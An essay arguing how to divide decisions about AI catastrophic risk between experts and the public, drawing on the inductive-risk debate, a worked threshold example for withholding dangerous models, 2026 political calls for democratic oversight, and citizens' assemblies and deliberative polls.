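Leaving the facts to experts and the values to citizens is difficult if technical verdicts themselves contain values. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that they always do. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more certainty that a drug is free of a deadly ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance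 of being wrong in such a decision *inductive risk*.

Suppose a company tests whether its new AI model could help a beginner make a biological weapon. Harmless models score 40 out of 100 on average and dangerous ones 60, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups and scores that follow a bell curve. One model in ten is dangerous. If releasing a dangerous model is *L* times as bad as withholding a harmless one, the company minimises the expected harm by withholding every model that scores above

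50 + 5 ln(9/L).

The 50 is the midpoint between the two averages, and the 9 is the ratio of harmless to dangerous models. The numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on *L*.

| How much worse it is to release a dangerous model | Withhold above | Harmless models withheld | Dangerous models released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 61 | 2% | 54% |
| 10 times worse | 49 | 17% | 15% |
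| 100 times worse | 38 | 58% | 1% |

A model that scores 55 is "safe to release" in the top row and "too dangerous" in the other two rows, so the testers could agree completely about the model and still give opposite verdicts.

It matters who chooses *L* because a company loses sales when it withholds a harmless model, while outsiders suffer most of the harm when it releases a dangerous one. If the company counted only a tenth of that harm, its threshold would rise by 5 ln 10, or about 12 points, even if everyone read the results correctly.

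In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists can report the probability of a hypothesis instead of accepting or rejecting it, and let others decide what to do with it. At a score of 50, which is equally common among harmless and dangerous models, the testers would report a 10% chance that the model was dangerous, without classifying it as either.

This helps, but values have already affected the result by then. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), by the philosopher Heather Douglas, describes how pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers three times to find out whether dioxin, a toxic pollutant, causes cancer. The three tumour counts differed because the pathologists had to decide how to classify ambiguous slides. AI testers make similar choices when they decide how long to keep trying to get a dangerous answer out of a model, or whether a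 nearly correct recipe counts as a success. Each choice makes one kind of error more likely and the other less likely.

In her later work, Douglas says that values can help scientists decide how much evidence is enough, but can't take the place of evidence. A tester who fears pandemics may demand more proof that a model is harmless, but must not record a failed recipe as a success.

Companies already decide how much evidence of danger should trigger stricter safeguards. Anthropic applied them when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model could give serious help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, though it hadn't established that it could. Another company could have looked at the same results and waited for proof of danger. Experts are needed to explain what a test can detect and how often it is wrong, but they have no special authority over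 how many harmless models a society should give up to stop one dangerous one.

### The calls for public control in 2026

On 26 August 2026, two weeks before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Bill Gates published *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, an essay asking for a plan to make sure that AI does more good than harm. He welcomed proposals from AI companies but said that the companies shouldn't lead. He wrote that some of the issues are outside their expertise and that "in a democratic society it's not their role to decide these things". He wanted a "public democratic process" that would include elected officials, policymakers, teachers, health workers and community leaders.

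Only one of Gates's two complaints is about expertise. The other would apply even to a company that understood everything about AI, because it would still have no right to decide how society should live with it. His example of a robot telling a patient that they have an incurable disease illustrates this. He sees no technical reason why a robot couldn't do it, but thinks it shouldn't.

His essay is vaguer about the process. The people on his list mostly hold positions of some kind, and he doesn't explain how to choose them or what would happen if they disagreed. His open letter to Congress of 4 December was more concrete but gave ordinary citizens less to do. According to IBTimes UK's *Bill Gates Warns 'Many Jobs Will Disappear, Some Permanently'* (2026), he asked for a federal body to coordinate policy, independent benchmarks for AI models, and a rule requiring leading developers to share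 safety evaluations with the government before releasing their models. These proposals would move decisions from companies to officials and specialists.

Senator Bernie Sanders has made the democratic complaint more bluntly. In March, when he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on AI data centres, a press release from his office called for "serious public debate and democratic oversight". On 15 September he told a meeting in Washington organised by the Future of Life Institute that the public had had "virtually no input into the AI revolution", according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Steve Bannon, who spoke next, also attacked the companies and agreed that the public should have more control, but he wanted to expel Chinese nationals from American laboratories, while Sanders hoped for a treaty with China.

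Sanders's complaint is only partly right. Voters had elected the politicians who declined to act, including Donald Trump, who called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", and the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, who wanted companies to police safety themselves. Inaction by an elected government can be a democratic choice, though few people had voted with AI in mind. But public control doesn't remove the need for expertise in judging claims like Trump's, because whether AI could destroy humanity is a question of fact that an election can't settle.

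Sanders himself would leave much to specialists. He wants a pause until "the most knowledgeable scientists in the country" have developed safety rules, according to The National's *'Clear safety rules' needed amid rapid AI advances, says Bernie Sanders* (2026). The bill that Sanders and Casar summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would also ban systems that match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The new regulator would then face Rudner's problem, because it would have to decide how broad a range is broad enough and how certain to be before banning a product.

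### Panic and capture

Critics worry that lawmakers will panic if they make policy during a wave of headlines. Johnson warned that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, the United States would lose the race to China. Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act is a well-known example of hasty law-making. In May 1991 a pit bull terrier badly injured a six-year-old girl in Bradford, newspapers demanded action, and by July Parliament had passed the Act, which banned certain types of dog. In 2018 a committee of MPs concluded that the law was failing to protect the public.

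Others fear capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. A commentary in Science and Culture Today called the September coverage a "highly convenient panic" and argued that Gates's approach would give Silicon Valley the powers of government. Gates had written that companies shouldn't lead. But the worry has some basis, because any regulator would need people who understand the most advanced models, and most of those people work for the companies that make the models.

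Waiting for the headlines to fade would reduce the danger of panic but increase the danger of capture. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper compared how several countries made rules about company takeovers. He found that managers usually got their way when voters weren't paying attention and had much less influence when voters were. In an April article, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, Sanders said the AI industry had already spent more than $185 million to keep the government from acting.

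### Asking a random sample

A deliberative poll tries to find out what the public would think if it had time to consider a question properly. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, proposed the method in 1988. It works like this:

1. Researchers survey a random sample of the public and invite the same people to a meeting.
2. The participants receive briefing material that advisers with opposing views have checked.
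3. They discuss it in small groups with a moderator, and agree on questions to put to panels of competing experts.
4. They answer the original survey again, in private.
5. Researchers compare the two sets of answers and, in the best studies, do the same with a similar group that stayed at home.

A citizens' assembly is usually smaller and lasts longer, often several weekends. Its members are also chosen by lottery and can question experts, but they write recommendations and vote on them.

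People change their minds in such meetings. In September 2019 Fishkin and his colleagues brought 526 American voters together in Texas for a long weekend. The share of Republican participants who wanted to deport undocumented immigrants fell from 79% before the meeting to 40% after it. A change that large suggests many of the original answers were loosely held, as John Zaller would expect.

In early 2019, researchers at the University of Manchester ran two citizens' juries on AI, with 18 people each, in Manchester and Coventry. Over five days, the jurors heard from expert witnesses and compared imaginary AI systems, some more accurate and others better at explaining their decisions. The jurors preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy for choosing job applicants and deciding which offenders should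 be offered rehabilitation. Britain's data-protection regulator used the results in its guidance on explaining AI decisions.

The researchers told the jurors how accurate the systems were, which left the jurors to decide how much accuracy to give up for an explanation. Their answers depended on what the system was used for. A specialist with a general rule favouring accuracy or explanation could easily have missed that.

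The largest exercise was a forum that Meta commissioned from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab in October 2023. The 1,545 participants, from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, met online in small groups, questioned experts and answered the same survey before and after. At the end, majorities in every country thought that AI had had a positive effect, and that chatbots should be able to use past conversations to improve their answers as long as users knew. These results don't by themselves show that the discussion changed anything, since there may have been majorities at the start. The bigger weakness is that Meta chose the subject, so participants could say how a chatbot should behave but not whether companies should build much more powerful systems.

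Britain's People's Panel on AI came closer to the debate over catastrophe. During the week of the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the campaign group Connected by Data had 11 randomly chosen people attend public events about AI and question the speakers. The panel recommended a global body to govern AI and further panels like their own. In early 2024, 60 Belgians chosen by lottery met over three weekends and wrote recommendations for their government, which then held the presidency of the Council of the European Union.

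Small panels can't measure public opinion precisely. If opinion is evenly divided, a random sample of 60 has a margin of error of about 13 points, compared with 2.5 for a sample of 1,545. They can also leave out whole points of view. If a tenth of the public holds some view, the chance that none of 11 randomly chosen people holds it is

0.9¹¹ ≈ 31%.

With 60 people the chance is about 0.2%. Lotteries don't remove selection effects either, because most people decline the invitation, and those who accept may be unusually interested in the subject. Organisers usually balance the panel by age, sex, education and region, and could also balance it by how worried people were about AI beforehand.

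### Who would do what

None of these exercises asked people how much risk of catastrophe they would accept. Lay people could answer that question if it were put to them as a choice, much as the jurors in Manchester and Coventry chose between accuracy and explanation. Testers would supply the error rates, as in the table above, and experts would describe the likely harm from each kind of mistake. An assembly would then choose a row of the table. The assembly's members wouldn't need to know how a neural network learns, but they would need to understand that a lower threshold keeps useful models off the market.

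When experts disagree, as the superforecasters and AI experts did in the 2022 tournament, organisers should give the assembly the full range of estimates. Citizens could say which safeguards they would want if the lowest estimate were right, and which if the highest were. The government could then see whether the experts' disagreement affected the decision.

The division of labour between experts and the public is weakest when someone has to choose the experts, because one-sided witnesses could mislead a citizens' assembly as easily as a jury of scientists. An evening with Nate Soares raised a Harvard audience's estimate of the danger from AI, and a different speaker might have lowered it. People who consider the risk high and people who consider it low therefore both need to choose some of the witnesses.

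Estlund's question also applies to the assembly. After several weekends of study its members know more than their neighbours, but that doesn't give them the right to rule. The philosopher Cristina Lafont makes this objection in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), arguing that letting such a group decide would mean asking everyone else to defer blindly. One answer is to have the assembly advise and the whole electorate decide, as Ireland did on abortion. In 2017 a citizens' assembly of 99 members and a chair recommended relaxing the country's constitutional ban, and politicians then put the question to a referendum, in which 66% of voters agreed.

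A referendum in one country can't settle whether to accept a risk that reaches every other country. If an American assembly chose to accept a 1% chance of extinction, it would also be choosing for people in Kenya and South Korea. A worldwide panel on AI is possible, since in 2021 the organisers of a Global Assembly on climate change chose 100 people from around the world by lottery. But no government had promised to follow that assembly's advice.
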